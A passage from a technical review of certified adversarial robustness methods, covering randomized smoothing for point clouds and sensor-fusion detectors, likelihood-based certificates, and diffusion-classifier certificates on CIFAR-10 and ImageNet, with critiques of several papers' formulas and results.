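| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 11% | 87% | 37% | 60% |

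Undefended networks label about 90% of the points correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from abstention, because in the first row the network mislabels only 6% of the points when it uses positions alone. The radius limits the total movement across all points, so a radius of 0.17 lets all 2,048 points move by 0.004 each.

In the results with normals, the noise alters only the points' positions, so the certificate covers only attackers who leave the normals unchanged. This assumption is reasonable if the normals come from a separate, trusted source. But software often calculates a scanned object's normals from its points, and moving the points then changes the normals too.

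Smoothing reduced accuracy less on images than on point clouds. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs, the certified model reached 88% accuracy at radius 0.17, compared with 91% for its base network. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise can move a point in a point cloud onto a different part of the object, which changes the point's correct label.

Certifying one cloud took 54 seconds with 1,000 copies and about 500 seconds with 10,000. Prediction uses the same procedure but can use fewer copies if the user accepts a larger α. Fischer and colleagues also replaced the coordinate noise with random rotations and reported 69% accuracy for a model certified against 3D rotations. The paper's appendix gives the range of angles.

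Later work has focused on images. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), for example, compares another probabilistic method with smoothing on Cityscapes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still describes segmentation as less studied than classification.

### Certificates for boxes

A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. The usual measure of a box's position is intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for one that misses the object completely.

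*VerifIoU* (2024) uses interval propagation to bound this overlap for an image network that draws one box around a runway. It leaves non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes, to future work.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies systems that combine a camera image with a LiDAR point cloud. The attacker can either rotate the car in front by up to 30° in each direction about the vertical axis or place it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. The data come from CARLA, a driving simulator, so the scans include the changes in visible surface that the earlier rotation certificates leave out.

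COMMIT has two separate goals, each of which must hold for every angle or distance in the range:

- **Detection:** the system reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8.
- **Overlap:** the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

### Bounding the confidence

COMMIT uses median smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and the cloud, runs the detector on many noisy copies and reports the median confidence. Suppose an attack then changes the image by a Euclidean distance Mx and the cloud by Mp. With noise levels σx and σp, let

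d = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²).

The new median is at least the Φ(−d) quantile of the original confidences. If both changes are 0.1 and both noise levels are 0.25, then d = 0.57 and Φ(−d) is about 0.29. The median therefore stays above 0.8 if at least 72% of the noisy copies originally had a confidence above 0.8.

Turning a car by 30° changes the input far more than a single certificate can cover, so COMMIT splits the range into 600 pieces of 0.1° and runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies of the input at one angle in each piece. The certified confidence is the lowest bound over all pieces. The allowed error of 5% has to cover all 600 pieces, which limits d, the size of the change divided by σ, to about 2.35. At σ = 0.25, the image and point cloud together can therefore change by at most 0.59 within a piece.

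The proof needs a bound on Mx and Mp for every angle in a piece, including those nobody simulated. COMMIT assumes that the inputs at the two ends of a piece differ at least as much as the inputs at any other two angles in it. The certificates depend on this assumption, which could be false. Huang and colleagues say it is hard to prove and support it with plots of image differences at randomly chosen angles. They show no such plots for point clouds, and two scans of a turning car may not have the same number of points to compare.

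### Bounding the overlap

Seven numbers define a box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its angle. COMMIT takes the median of each number and bounds it above and below in the same way as the confidence. It then divides the smallest possible intersection with the true box by the largest possible union.

To bound the intersection, it draws an envelope around all the boxes that the seven ranges allow, then subtracts the envelope's area outside the true box from the predicted box's area. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box is exact except that its position may be off by up to 0.2 metres in each horizontal direction. The envelope measures 4.4 by 2.4 metres, so 2.56 square metres lie outside the true box. The bound on the IoU is (8 − 2.56)/(8 + 2.56), or 0.52. The true worst case is 0.75, because a box of the same size can't extend past the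 true box on all four sides at once.

This looseness helps explain why COMMIT certified no boxes at an IoU of 0.8. In the example, certifying 0.8 would require the centre to be within about 7 centimetres in each direction, even though the true IoU would be 0.8 with an error of 15 centimetres.

Anyone implementing the method should also check how it divides the error probability, because the printed pseudocode divides it by the number of pieces but not by the 14 bounds on the box. The overall error probability could therefore in principle reach 70% instead of 5%. Dividing by 14 as well would correct this and lower the limit on d only from 2.35 to 2.26. The pseudocode also uses α for both an error probability and a confidence level.

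### Does combining sensors help?

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors on 62 simulated scenes for each transformation. MonoCon uses only the camera, SECOND uses only LiDAR, and CLOCs and FocalsConv use both. The table shows the share of scenes they certified.

| Goal | Alteration | MonoCon | SECOND | CLOCs | FocalsConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Turn, ±10° | 75.8% | 0% | 88.7% | 100% |
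| | Turn, ±20° | 75.8% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| | Turn, ±30° | 75.8% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| | Distance, 10–11 m | 64.5% | 0% | 67.7% | 54.8% |
| | Distance, 10–15 m | 27.4% | 0% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Overlap | Turn, ±10° | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Turn, ±20° | 0% | 100% | 69.4% | 0% |
| | Turn, ±30° | 0% | 0% | 53.2% | 0% |
| | Distance, 10–11 m | 41.9% | 0% | 79.0% | 0% |
| | Distance, 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 48.4% | 0% |

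They conclude that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. The CLOCs results support this for changes in distance. For turns, the result depends on the model and on whether the goal is to detect the car or to box it accurately. FocalsConv always detects the turning car, but none of its boxes has a certified IoU of 0.5. At ±20°, LiDAR alone certifies more boxes than CLOCs, and the camera alone certifies more detections.

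The zeros for SECOND's detections also depend on the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, SECOND is certified in every scene for turns of up to 25°, compared with 67.7% of scenes for CLOCs. Different detectors can give different scores to equally reliable detections, so a single threshold doesn't compare them fairly. SECOND's overlap results are also uncertain, because one table in the paper gives 100% for all 62 scenes at ±10° while another gives 0% for 15 of the same scenes.

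A useful detector has to meet both goals in the same scene, but the paper only reports them separately. For turns of up to 30°, CLOCs met the detection goal in 31 scenes and the overlap goal in 33, so it could have met both in anywhere from 2 to 31 scenes.

Smoothing can also make a detector worse. When Huang and colleagues tested turns of up to 20° in steps of 0.01°, the original CLOCs model's confidence stayed above 0.8 in every scene, but the smoothed version's did so in only half. At ±30°, however, smoothing raised the share of scenes above 0.8 from 3.2% to 50%.

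### The distance to a driving system

All the scenes come from 15 places in one simulated town, with a single car to find and images of only 64 by 87 pixels. Huang and colleagues certify turning and changes of distance separately, so their certificates don't cover a car that does both. They call the extension to several objects straightforward, but they don't test it. The smoothed detector would have to match boxes across noisy copies that may contain different numbers of boxes. It would also have to run the detector many times for every frame while the car is moving.

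COMMIT doesn't protect against false objects or the injected and deleted points that Zhang and colleagues simulate in ATLAS. *MMCert* (2024) may be a better starting point for those attacks. It classifies random subsamples of each sensor's input and combines the results, much as PointGuard does with points. Its experiments cover road segmentation and emotion recognition, but not bounding-box detection.

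A brief search of preprints found no certified LiDAR detector or fusion system newer than COMMIT. Recent studies of LiDAR detectors mostly test them with attacks. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests six detectors this way at increasing levels of perturbation, because a single attack could succeed either because the detector is weak or because the attack is unusually strong.

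## Certifying a generative classifier from its own likelihoods

Randomized smoothing can certify a generative classifier like any other model, but the classifier's own class likelihoods can sometimes provide a certificate without a vote over noisy copies of the input. If a small change to the input can move the likelihoods only a little, and the winning class leads by more than that movement could erase, the label can't change.

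### Two Gaussian classes

The simplest case has two equally common classes, each following a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction. Apart from a constant that both classes share, the log likelihood of x under class i is −‖x − μᵢ‖²/(2σ²), where μᵢ is the mean of the class. The squared length of x cancels when one log likelihood is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them is a linear function of x. Moving x by a distance r lowers the gap by at most r‖μ₁ − μ₂‖/σ², and moving it straight towards the other mean lowers it by exactly that much. The certified radius is therefore

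R = gap × σ² / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

If the gap is 6, the variance 1 and the distance between the means 4, the radius is 1.5. One input with this gap lies on the line between the means, 0.5 from the first and 3.5 from the second. The boundary crosses that line at the midpoint, 2 from each mean, so the input is 1.5 from the boundary.

This radius is exact, because an attacker who moves any further in the right direction changes the label. Unlike a smoothing radius, it has no upper limit set by the number of samples.

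Even an exact certificate can't make overlapping classes robust. When the class means are 4 apart and the variance is 1, the classifier labels 97.7% of inputs correctly, but only 84.1% are correct and at least 1 away from the boundary, and 50% are correct and at least 2 away.

Unequal class frequencies only shift the gap by a constant. If the second class is ten times as common as the first, the gap of 6 falls by ln 10 to 3.7, and the radius falls to 0.92.

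### What is missing for deep models

The Gaussian certificate requires the size of the gap at x and a limit on how fast the gap can change. Both are hard to obtain for a deep generative model.

Many deep models provide only a lower bound on each log likelihood, such as the ELBO, and comparing lower bounds doesn't determine which class is more likely. If the bounds are −100 for "cat" and −106 for "dog", the true values could be −99 and −95, which would make "dog" more likely. A certificate can avoid this problem by treating the bounds as scores and proving that the class with the highest score stays the same, whether or not the scores are close to the true log likelihoods.

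The speed of change is harder to determine. For Gaussian classes it follows from the distance between the means, but a deep network's output can change sharply between two nearby inputs.

Schott and co-authors made an early attempt in 2018 with analysis by synthesis, which they applied to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their classifier has a separate generative model for each digit. For each model, it searches for the image the model could produce that best explains the input, then compares the results. The researchers derived lower bounds on how much an attacker must change the input, and also attacked the classifier.

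Such a bound can be derived for a simplified classifier that picks the digit whose model can produce an image closest to the input. Moving the input by r changes its distance to any fixed set of images by at most r, so the bound doesn't require a network gradient. If the nearest possible "3" is at distance 2 and the nearest possible "8" is at distance 5, the input stays closer to a "3" than to any "8" after any movement smaller than (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5.

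This bound can be well below the true radius, because it assumes that the input can move directly away from the "3" and directly towards the "8" at the same time. For example, if each class has only one image, with the "3" at (0, 0) and the "8" at (4, 0), an input at (0, 3) is at distances 3 and 5 from them, so the bound is 1. The true radius is 2.

The bound also requires a complete search. If the optimizer finds an "8" at distance 5 but misses one at distance 3, the calculation gives a bound of 1.5 when only 0.5 is justified. For a deep generative model, an ordinary optimizer can't rule out having missed a closer example.

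### Ellipsoids in feature space

A more recent approach returns to Gaussian classes, but places them in the features of a pretrained network instead of in the pixels. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. Each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix Σᵢ, so its contours are ellipsoids. The score of class i for a feature vector z is

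−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the frequency of the class. This is twice the log likelihood plus twice the log frequency, apart from a shared constant. Statisticians know the resulting classifier as quadratic discriminant analysis.

Because the covariances differ, the boundary between two classes is curved, and the certificate has to allow for the curvature. Let m be the lead of the winning score over the runner-up, and let 2c be the steepest slope of the lead over any rival at z. Let k be the amount by which the smallest eigenvalue of Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹, over all rivals i, lies below zero, where Σ is the winner's covariance. If no eigenvalue is negative, k = 0. After a movement of length r, the lead is at least m − 2cr − kr². This stays positive up to

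R = m / (c + √(c² + km)).

With equal covariances k is 0, and for two classes the formula reduces to the exact Gaussian radius above.

The curvature matters when the rival class is more spread out than the winner. Suppose the winner has mean 0 and variance 1, and the rival has mean 4 and variance 4. At z = 0, m is 5.39, c is 1 and k is 0.75, so the radius is 1.66, which is exactly the distance at which the label changes. Without the curvature term, the radius would be 2.69, which is too large.

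With more than two classes, the formula can give a smaller radius than necessary, because it combines the smallest lead with the steepest slope even if they belong to different rival classes. In the first example, adding a third class with its mean 10 away on the other side leaves the true radius at 1.5, but the formula's result drops to 0.6. Computing a separate radius for each rival and taking the smallest gives 1.5 again, with little extra computation.

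### From features to pixels

The radius so far applies to the features, but an attacker changes pixels. Converting it to an input radius requires a Lipschitz constant L for the encoder, the network that computes the features. L bounds how much the encoder can stretch distances, so if L is 10, a feature radius of 1.5 becomes an input radius of 0.15.

The theorem for the input radius in Emmanouilidis and colleagues' paper is misprinted. The whole denominator should be multiplied by L, but the printed formula multiplies only the square root. With k = 0 and L = 10, this makes the radius 82% too large. The formula in the proof multiplies both terms by L, but it also contains a stray eigenvalue, which is zero when the covariances are equal. The safe version is the feature radius divided by L.

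A more serious problem is that the experiments only estimate L. They use CLEVER, which samples the network's gradients near the input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest one. The true maximum could be higher, and an attacker looks for the steep directions that random sampling tends to miss. If the estimate is half the true value, the reported radius is twice what the proof supports. The input-space radius is therefore an estimate with no stated error probability, unlike the feature-space radius, which is a deterministic certificate.

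The encoder in the experiments is FARE-4, a version of the image-text model CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks. Emmanouilidis and colleagues added a few layers and trained them to give each class a roughly Gaussian shape in 128 dimensions. The table compares their results with the best smoothing method they list at each radius. All radii are in input space.

| Dataset | Radius | Ellipsoid classifier | Best smoothing method listed |
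|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| | 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| | 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| | 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% |

The guarantees in the two columns differ because the smoothing results are probabilistic certificates, whereas the ellipsoid results depend on an unproven estimate of L. The CIFAR-10 comparison also leaves out smoothing methods that use diffusion models. One of these, DensePure, ranks first on ImageNet at both radii.

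The ellipsoid classifier took 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 36.5 for DensePure and 3.0 for ordinary smoothing. Evaluating the radius formula should take a fraction of a second, so most of the time probably goes into estimating L. A proven bound on L would make the certificate sound, but for a network as large as CLIP, the bound would probably be high enough to make the radii very small.

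The feature-space certificate holds even if the features aren't Gaussian, because it concerns a fixed quadratic formula. A poor fit can only reduce the classifier's accuracy or its margins. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true features and the fitted mixture is at most ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than it would be for data drawn from the mixture. For ε = 0.02 that is 10 percentage points, and for ε of 2 or more the result guarantees nothing. They report that all classes pass a test of normality, but they don't measure ε. Certifying a set of test images gives the same information more directly.

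### The diffusion classifier

A diffusion classifier works on the pixels themselves. Its score for class y is minus the diffusion model's weighted average error in restoring noisy copies of the image x under that class, taken over T noise levels:

s(y) = −(1/(DT)) Σₜ wₜ E‖h(x + σₜε, σₜ, y) − x‖².

Here h is the restored image, σₜ is the noise level, ε is standard Gaussian noise and wₜ is a weight. D is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities.

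With one choice of weights, the sum is an ELBO up to scale and a constant, so the scores would approximate log likelihoods. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, Chen and colleagues measured 44.5% accuracy with these weights, 85.8% with equal weights and 94.9% with the weights used to train the diffusion model. The most accurate version therefore applies Bayes' rule only loosely. This does not affect the certificate, which does not require the scores to be log likelihoods.

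### Moving the gradient off the network

To certify the label, one has to limit how fast each score can change with x. Differentiating the score directly would require the gradient of h, a large neural network with no useful bound on its slope. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a change of variables. For a single noise level σ, the argument goes as follows:

1. Write u for the noisy image x + σε. The expected error is then an integral over all noisy images, ∫ p(u | x)‖h(u) − x‖² du, where p(u | x) is a Gaussian density centred at x.
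2. Differentiate with respect to x. The network now depends only on u, so its gradient never appears. Only the density and the subtracted x contribute, and the gradient is E[(ε/σ)‖h(u) − x‖²] − 2E[h(u) − x].
3. Bound the first term. All image values and network outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error lies between 0 and D. The term therefore has length at most √(2/π) × D/σ.
4. Bound the second term. No difference h(u) − x is longer than √D, so this term is at most 2√D.
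5. Add the two bounds, multiply by the weight and divide by D. Then average over the noise levels.

The printed theorem uses 2√D/σ in step 4. With that version, the slope of each score is at most

L = (√(2/π) + 2/√D) × (1/T) Σₜ wₜ/σₜ.

If the top class's score leads every other score by at least g, moving the input a distance r can lower the top score by at most Lr and raise another class's score by at most Lr, so the label cannot change for distances up to r = g/(2L).

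The extra division by σ is a mistake that makes the second term too small when σ is above 1. In most cases, slack in step 3 makes up for it. The constant in that step, √(2/π), is twice as large as necessary, since Chen and colleagues derive 1/√(2π) for the same kind of average in their appendix. For CIFAR-10 images, this slack covers the mistake at noise levels up to about 12. Using the smaller constant and correcting the second term would nearly double the radius at noise levels of 1 or below.

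The certificate is still probabilistic, because a computer can only estimate the expected errors by sampling random noise. Chen and colleagues suggest using Bernstein's inequality, which gives confidence bounds for averages of bounded quantities. But unlike randomized smoothing, the method doesn't use a majority vote, and its certificate applies to the diffusion classifier itself.

### How small the radii are

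Chen and colleagues state that this method cannot certify a radius above 0.39, and they report an average measured radius of 0.156 in their main text. Their appendix shows that this average depends almost entirely on the weights. The last column shows how many of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image an attacker could change by one brightness level out of 255 within that radius.

| Weights | Average certified radius | Values that may change by one level |
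|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Equal at all noise levels | 0.009 | 5 |
| Zero at noise levels up to 0.5 | 0.156 | 1,582 |

With the original weights, the average certificate covers no change at all to an ordinary 8-bit image.

Low noise levels shrink the certified radius because the slope bound contains 1/σ, where σ is the noise level. Noise of 0.01 barely hides a change of the same size, so the bound must cover a network that reacts to that change completely. Suppose a classifier uses two noise levels, 0.01 and 1, with equal weights. Even if the winning class had an error of 0 and every rival had the largest possible error, the certified radius would be only 0.012, whereas it could reach 0.60 without the lower noise level.

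But the classifier needs the lightly noised images to classify accurately. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for the version with a radius of 0.156, so its usefulness is unclear. They also point out that shifting weight to high noise levels makes robustness easier to prove but may reduce the true robustness, because the network then judges noisier images.

The figure of 0.39 depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. It comes from a version of the theorem for class probabilities instead of scores, and assumes that the winning class has probability 1. Dividing all the scores by 10 would also divide their slopes by 10, and the same calculation would then give a limit of 3.9, but the label and every radius computed from the scores would stay the same.

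The probability version also contains an error. It combines the changes in the scores as if they were independent coordinates, although an attacker could move them all in the worst direction at once. This makes the slope bound too small by a factor of √2, and correcting it lowers 0.39 to about 0.28. The experiments used scores, so the error doesn't affect the average radii.

These results don't show that diffusion classifiers are fragile. The proof assumes that the score changes at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the altered one, which is unlikely for a real network. Chen and colleagues think the ordinary diffusion classifier is more robust in practice than the noised diffusion classifiers they developed to obtain larger certificates. They don't prove this. Their intuition rests on the ordinary classifier receiving both clean and noisy images.

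### Does the bound hold up for larger images?

The slope bound L stays small as the number of image values D grows, but only because the scores are divided by D, which also shrinks the gap between classes. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take L's weak dependence on D as a sign of inherent robustness.

Suppose the average squared error per image value is 0.010 for "cat" and 0.012 for "dog", with a weight of 1. The gap is 0.002, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 50.05%. Without the division by D, the gap would be 6.1 and the probability 99.8%. The certified radius g/(2L) would stay the same, because the gap g and the slope L would both be 3,072 times as large. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that rescaling the scores leaves the certificate unchanged.

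For the same reason, a small measured slope is weak evidence of robustness. In a search for the steepest change in class probability on CIFAR-10, no measured slope exceeded 0.02. At that slope, a lead of 50.05% to 49.95% would still disappear after a movement of 0.025.

The important question is how the gap changes as images grow, which is easy to calculate for a toy classifier with two classes. Each class contains a single image, which a perfect diffusion model restores whatever the noise, so the classifier picks the class whose image is nearer to the input. The two images differ by 0.2 in some of their values, and the input is one of them. The table uses a noise level of 1 and the slope bound as printed. Its second image size is 64 × 64 pixels in colour.

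| Image values D | Values that differ | Gap | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | all | 0.0400 | 0.024 | 5.5 |
| 12,288 | all | 0.0400 | 0.025 | 11.1 |
| 3,072 | 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 1.0 |
| 12,288 | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 1.0 |

When the classes differ everywhere, the gap doesn't shrink as images grow, and the true radius doubles while the certified one stays almost the same. When they differ in only 100 values, the true radius is constant and the certified one falls by a factor of four. In both cases, the certified radius becomes a smaller fraction of the true one. A slope bound that doesn't depend on D is therefore no evidence that the classifier stays robust in high dimensions.

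The certified radius is far below the true one even in this simple case, because the proof assumes only that the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. It can't take advantage of a network whose outputs hardly change with its input. A tighter bound would need more information about the particular network.

### Changing the model instead of the input

All these certificates take the model's estimates as given and show how far an attacker can change the input without changing the label. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, keep the input fixed and measure how far the model's probabilities can change before the label does. The probabilities can be wrong because the training data is limited, the model is unsuitable, or the data in use differs from the training data. A prediction that stays the same despite large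 errors in them should be more trustworthy.

The robustness value of a prediction is the size of the smallest change to the model's probability distribution that makes another label possible. It is not a certificate in the sense used in the other sections, because its threat model does not include changes to the input.

The naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features of an input are independent once the class is known. It scores each class by multiplying the class's frequency by the probability of each observed feature under that class. If each of these probability distributions may change separately, the worst case is easy to find. Every observed feature gets its lowest allowed probability under the predicted class and its highest under the rival, and the class frequencies also shift in the rival's favour. The label is robust if the predicted class still wins against every rival.

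Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and an input has two binary features, both present. The features have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 under A, and 0.3 and 0.4 under B. The products are 0.56 and 0.12, so the classifier gives A a probability of 82% and chooses it.

One way to allow for errors is ε-contamination, which replaces a share ε of each distribution with an arbitrary one. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities under A can fall to 0.72 and 0.63, and those under B can rise to 0.37 and 0.46. The products are then 0.45 for A and 0.17 for B, so A still wins, even if the class frequencies change by the same rule. A larger ε can only make the worst case worse, so a simple search can find the largest ε at which A still wins, about 0.21.

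But changing a single feature of the input can change the label, even though a fifth of every distribution in the model could be wrong without affecting the original label. If the first feature is absent, the products are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for B, and the classifier chooses B.

Detavernier and De Bock also apply the method to generative forests, which are mixtures of decision trees that each define a joint probability distribution over the features and the class. They change the weights inside the trees. Besides ε-contamination, they limit these changes by total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some outcomes to others, and by chi-squared divergence, which counts changes to rare outcomes more heavily.

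On benchmark datasets, predictions with higher robustness values were more often correct, and the value was competitive with uncertainty-based measures of trustworthiness. It can therefore help decide which predictions a person should check, but it doesn't protect against someone who alters the input.

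## Certifying a diffusion classifier with added noise

The direct slope bound gives small radii because it assumes the scores always change at their maximum rate. Randomized smoothing avoids this assumption because a vote share near 100% can only fall slowly at first. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the winning class gets 99% of the votes. Assuming the share always falls at its maximum rate would give a certified radius of 0.31, while the usual smoothing formula gives 0.58. With 99.9% of the votes, the radii are 0.31 and 0.77.

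Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to a diffusion classifier and certified more than half of their CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75. The best average radius from the slope bound was 0.156. Certifying the larger radii takes at least 10 million network calls per image.

### Scoring an image that is already noisy

In smoothing, the base classifier receives only noisy copies of the input, but the plain diffusion classifier is built for clean images. It compares the restored image with its input, and even a perfect restoration won't match a noisy input. At σ = 0.25, the noise alone adds about 0.06 to the average squared error per image value, far more than the 0.002 gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example.

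Chen and colleagues derived two scores for noisy images. The Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) uses an ELBO for the noisy image itself. For a noisy copy u and a class y, it works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level s above σ, and add extra noise e to u so that the total noise has standard deviation s.
2. Have the diffusion model restore the result under class y.
3. Compute the target u − (σ²/(s² − σ²))e.
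4. Measure the squared distance between the restored image and the target, and multiply it by a weight.
5. Repeat for other noise levels above σ and add up the results. The class with the smallest total wins.

The paper presents this as a comparison between two predictions of a slightly less noisy image, but its formula simplifies to these steps. The subtraction in step 3 makes the noise left in the target independent of the noise in the network's input. When σ = 0, the target is the clean image and the score is the same as the plain diffusion classifier's.

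The target in EPNDC is still noisy, with a noise standard deviation of 0.29 at σ = 0.25 and s = 0.5. The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) instead uses the diffusion model's restoration of u, computed without a class label, as the target. This takes only one more network call per noisy copy.

Chen and colleagues show that the APNDC score corresponds to an ELBO for the average log likelihood of many fresh noisy copies of the restored image. They therefore describe APNDC as an ensemble of EPNDCs that needs almost no extra computation. The correspondence isn't exact, because the derivation adds noise to the restored image, while the method adds it to u.

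The printed pseudocode for both methods lacks a minus sign. Followed literally, it would choose the class with the largest error.

### Why a loose bound is safe

An ELBO can be far below the true log likelihood, and the gap can differ between classes, so EPNDC and APNDC may mislabel a noisy copy. Such mistakes take votes away from the correct class, but they can't invalidate the certificate, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. If they lower the winning class's provable share of votes from 95% to 85%, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 falls from 0.41 to 0.26.

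The base classifier may also use random noise in its calculations, as long as it draws new noise for every copy. The deployed system must use the same weights and number of noise levels as the certified one, since changing either produces a different classifier.

With the weights that make the sum a true ELBO, EPNDC labelled 67.5% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly at σ = 0.25. Ignoring all noise levels up to 1 raised this to 82.8%, although the sum is then no longer an ELBO.

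### Denoising first, then classifying

A diffusion model can also help an ordinary classifier by removing the noise before classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach with a specially trained denoiser in front of a fixed, pretrained classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

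In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the special denoiser with an existing diffusion model, without training any model themselves. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best result.

The method must match the smoothing noise to a step of the diffusion model. Many diffusion models scale down pixel values as they add noise, so a clean image x becomes √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where a falls from 1 towards 0. The right step is the one where (1 − a)/a = σ². For σ = 0.5 this gives a = 0.8, so the program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 and the model estimates the clean image in a single step. If the model uses pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, σ is twice as large in the model's units.

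In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) denoise each noisy copy in several steps, repeat this with different random seeds, and label the copy by majority vote. The usual smoothing vote then combines the labels of all copies. They report that certified accuracy on ImageNet was 7% higher on average than with earlier methods.

They also explain why denoising helps. Starting from a noisy image u, an ideal diffusion model returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

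p(x) exp(−‖x − u‖²/(2σ²)),

where p(x) is the density of x among real images. The result is therefore likely to be a common image close to u. Suppose that one image has the right label, another has the wrong label, and they are a distance of 4 apart. If the correctly labelled image is ten times as common, then at σ = 0.5 the point where both are equally likely is 2.14 away from it instead of 2. Nobody can compute such regions for real photographs, so DensePure still gets its certificates from smoothing.

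Denoising takes far more time than classifying. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image, using a single step for each, and 11 seconds to classify them. DiffSmooth therefore denoises each copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding a little fresh noise, and averages the classifier's confidence over these versions. This requires a classifier trained to cope with noise.

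DiffSmooth raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet from 36.0% to 53.0% at a radius of 1.5. The paper also reports an improvement from 42.2% to 48.2% at a radius of 1.0, but certified accuracy can't be lower at a smaller radius. The 1.0 is probably a misprint for 2.0, where DensePure's certified accuracy is 42.2%.

All these methods use one noise level for every image, so raising it to certify larger radii also lowers accuracy without an attack. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) starts with the highest noise level and accepts its label if the vote share is above a threshold. Otherwise it tries the next lower level, and it abstains if no level passes. In one comparison, this method and a fine-tuned diffusion model together raised accuracy without an attack from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

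The certificate has to account for the noise levels the procedure skipped, because an attacker might push a wrong label over the threshold at one of them. For example, if the threshold is one half and "cat" gets 40% of the votes and "dog" 30% at σ = 1, the procedure moves on to σ = 0.25, where "cat" gets 99%. The vote at σ = 0.25 alone would allow a radius of 0.58. But an alteration of size 0.52 could raise "dog" to 50% at σ = 1, so the certified radius is 0.52. The printed formula assumes a threshold of one half. With a higher threshold, a smaller alteration could push the winning label's share below the threshold.

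More recent papers still build on denoising. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts a text-to-image model as the denoiser for CLIP, without training data. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the proof to denoising over many steps that adapt to the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion denoiser in its base classifiers. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

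The same approach could help with point clouds. A point cloud denoiser might considerably raise the small radii that *3DeformRS* measured for networks trained without noise, and the proof would not need to change.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested 512 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each and an error probability of 0.001. The table compares their results with published figures for other methods. The accuracy without an attack is that of the model used at radius 0.25, while the figures in the last column often come from a separate model with more noise.

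| Method | Extra training data | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian smoothing | no | 75.0% | 61.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| One-step denoising, ordinary classifier | yes | 88.0% | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| DensePure | yes | 87.6% | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Denoising, plain diffusion classifier | no | 87.5% | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
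| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | no | 89.1% | 77.4% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | no | 89.5% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | no | 91.2% | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

At a radius of 0.5, APNDC with 1,000 noise levels certified 70.7%, 6.1 percentage points more than DensePure.

With only 512 images, each APNDC figure is uncertain by plus or minus 3 to 4 percentage points. APNDC's lead over DensePure is probably real at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, but the difference at 1.0 is too small to be meaningful. The comparison also omits DiffSmooth, for which Zhang and colleagues report 43.6% at a radius of 1.0.

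APNDC achieves this without outside data. It uses a single diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary classifiers in the one-step and DensePure rows benefit from ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection. A better diffusion model doesn't seem to explain the lead, because when Chen and colleagues repeated the one-step method with their own diffusion model, they got results close to the published ones.

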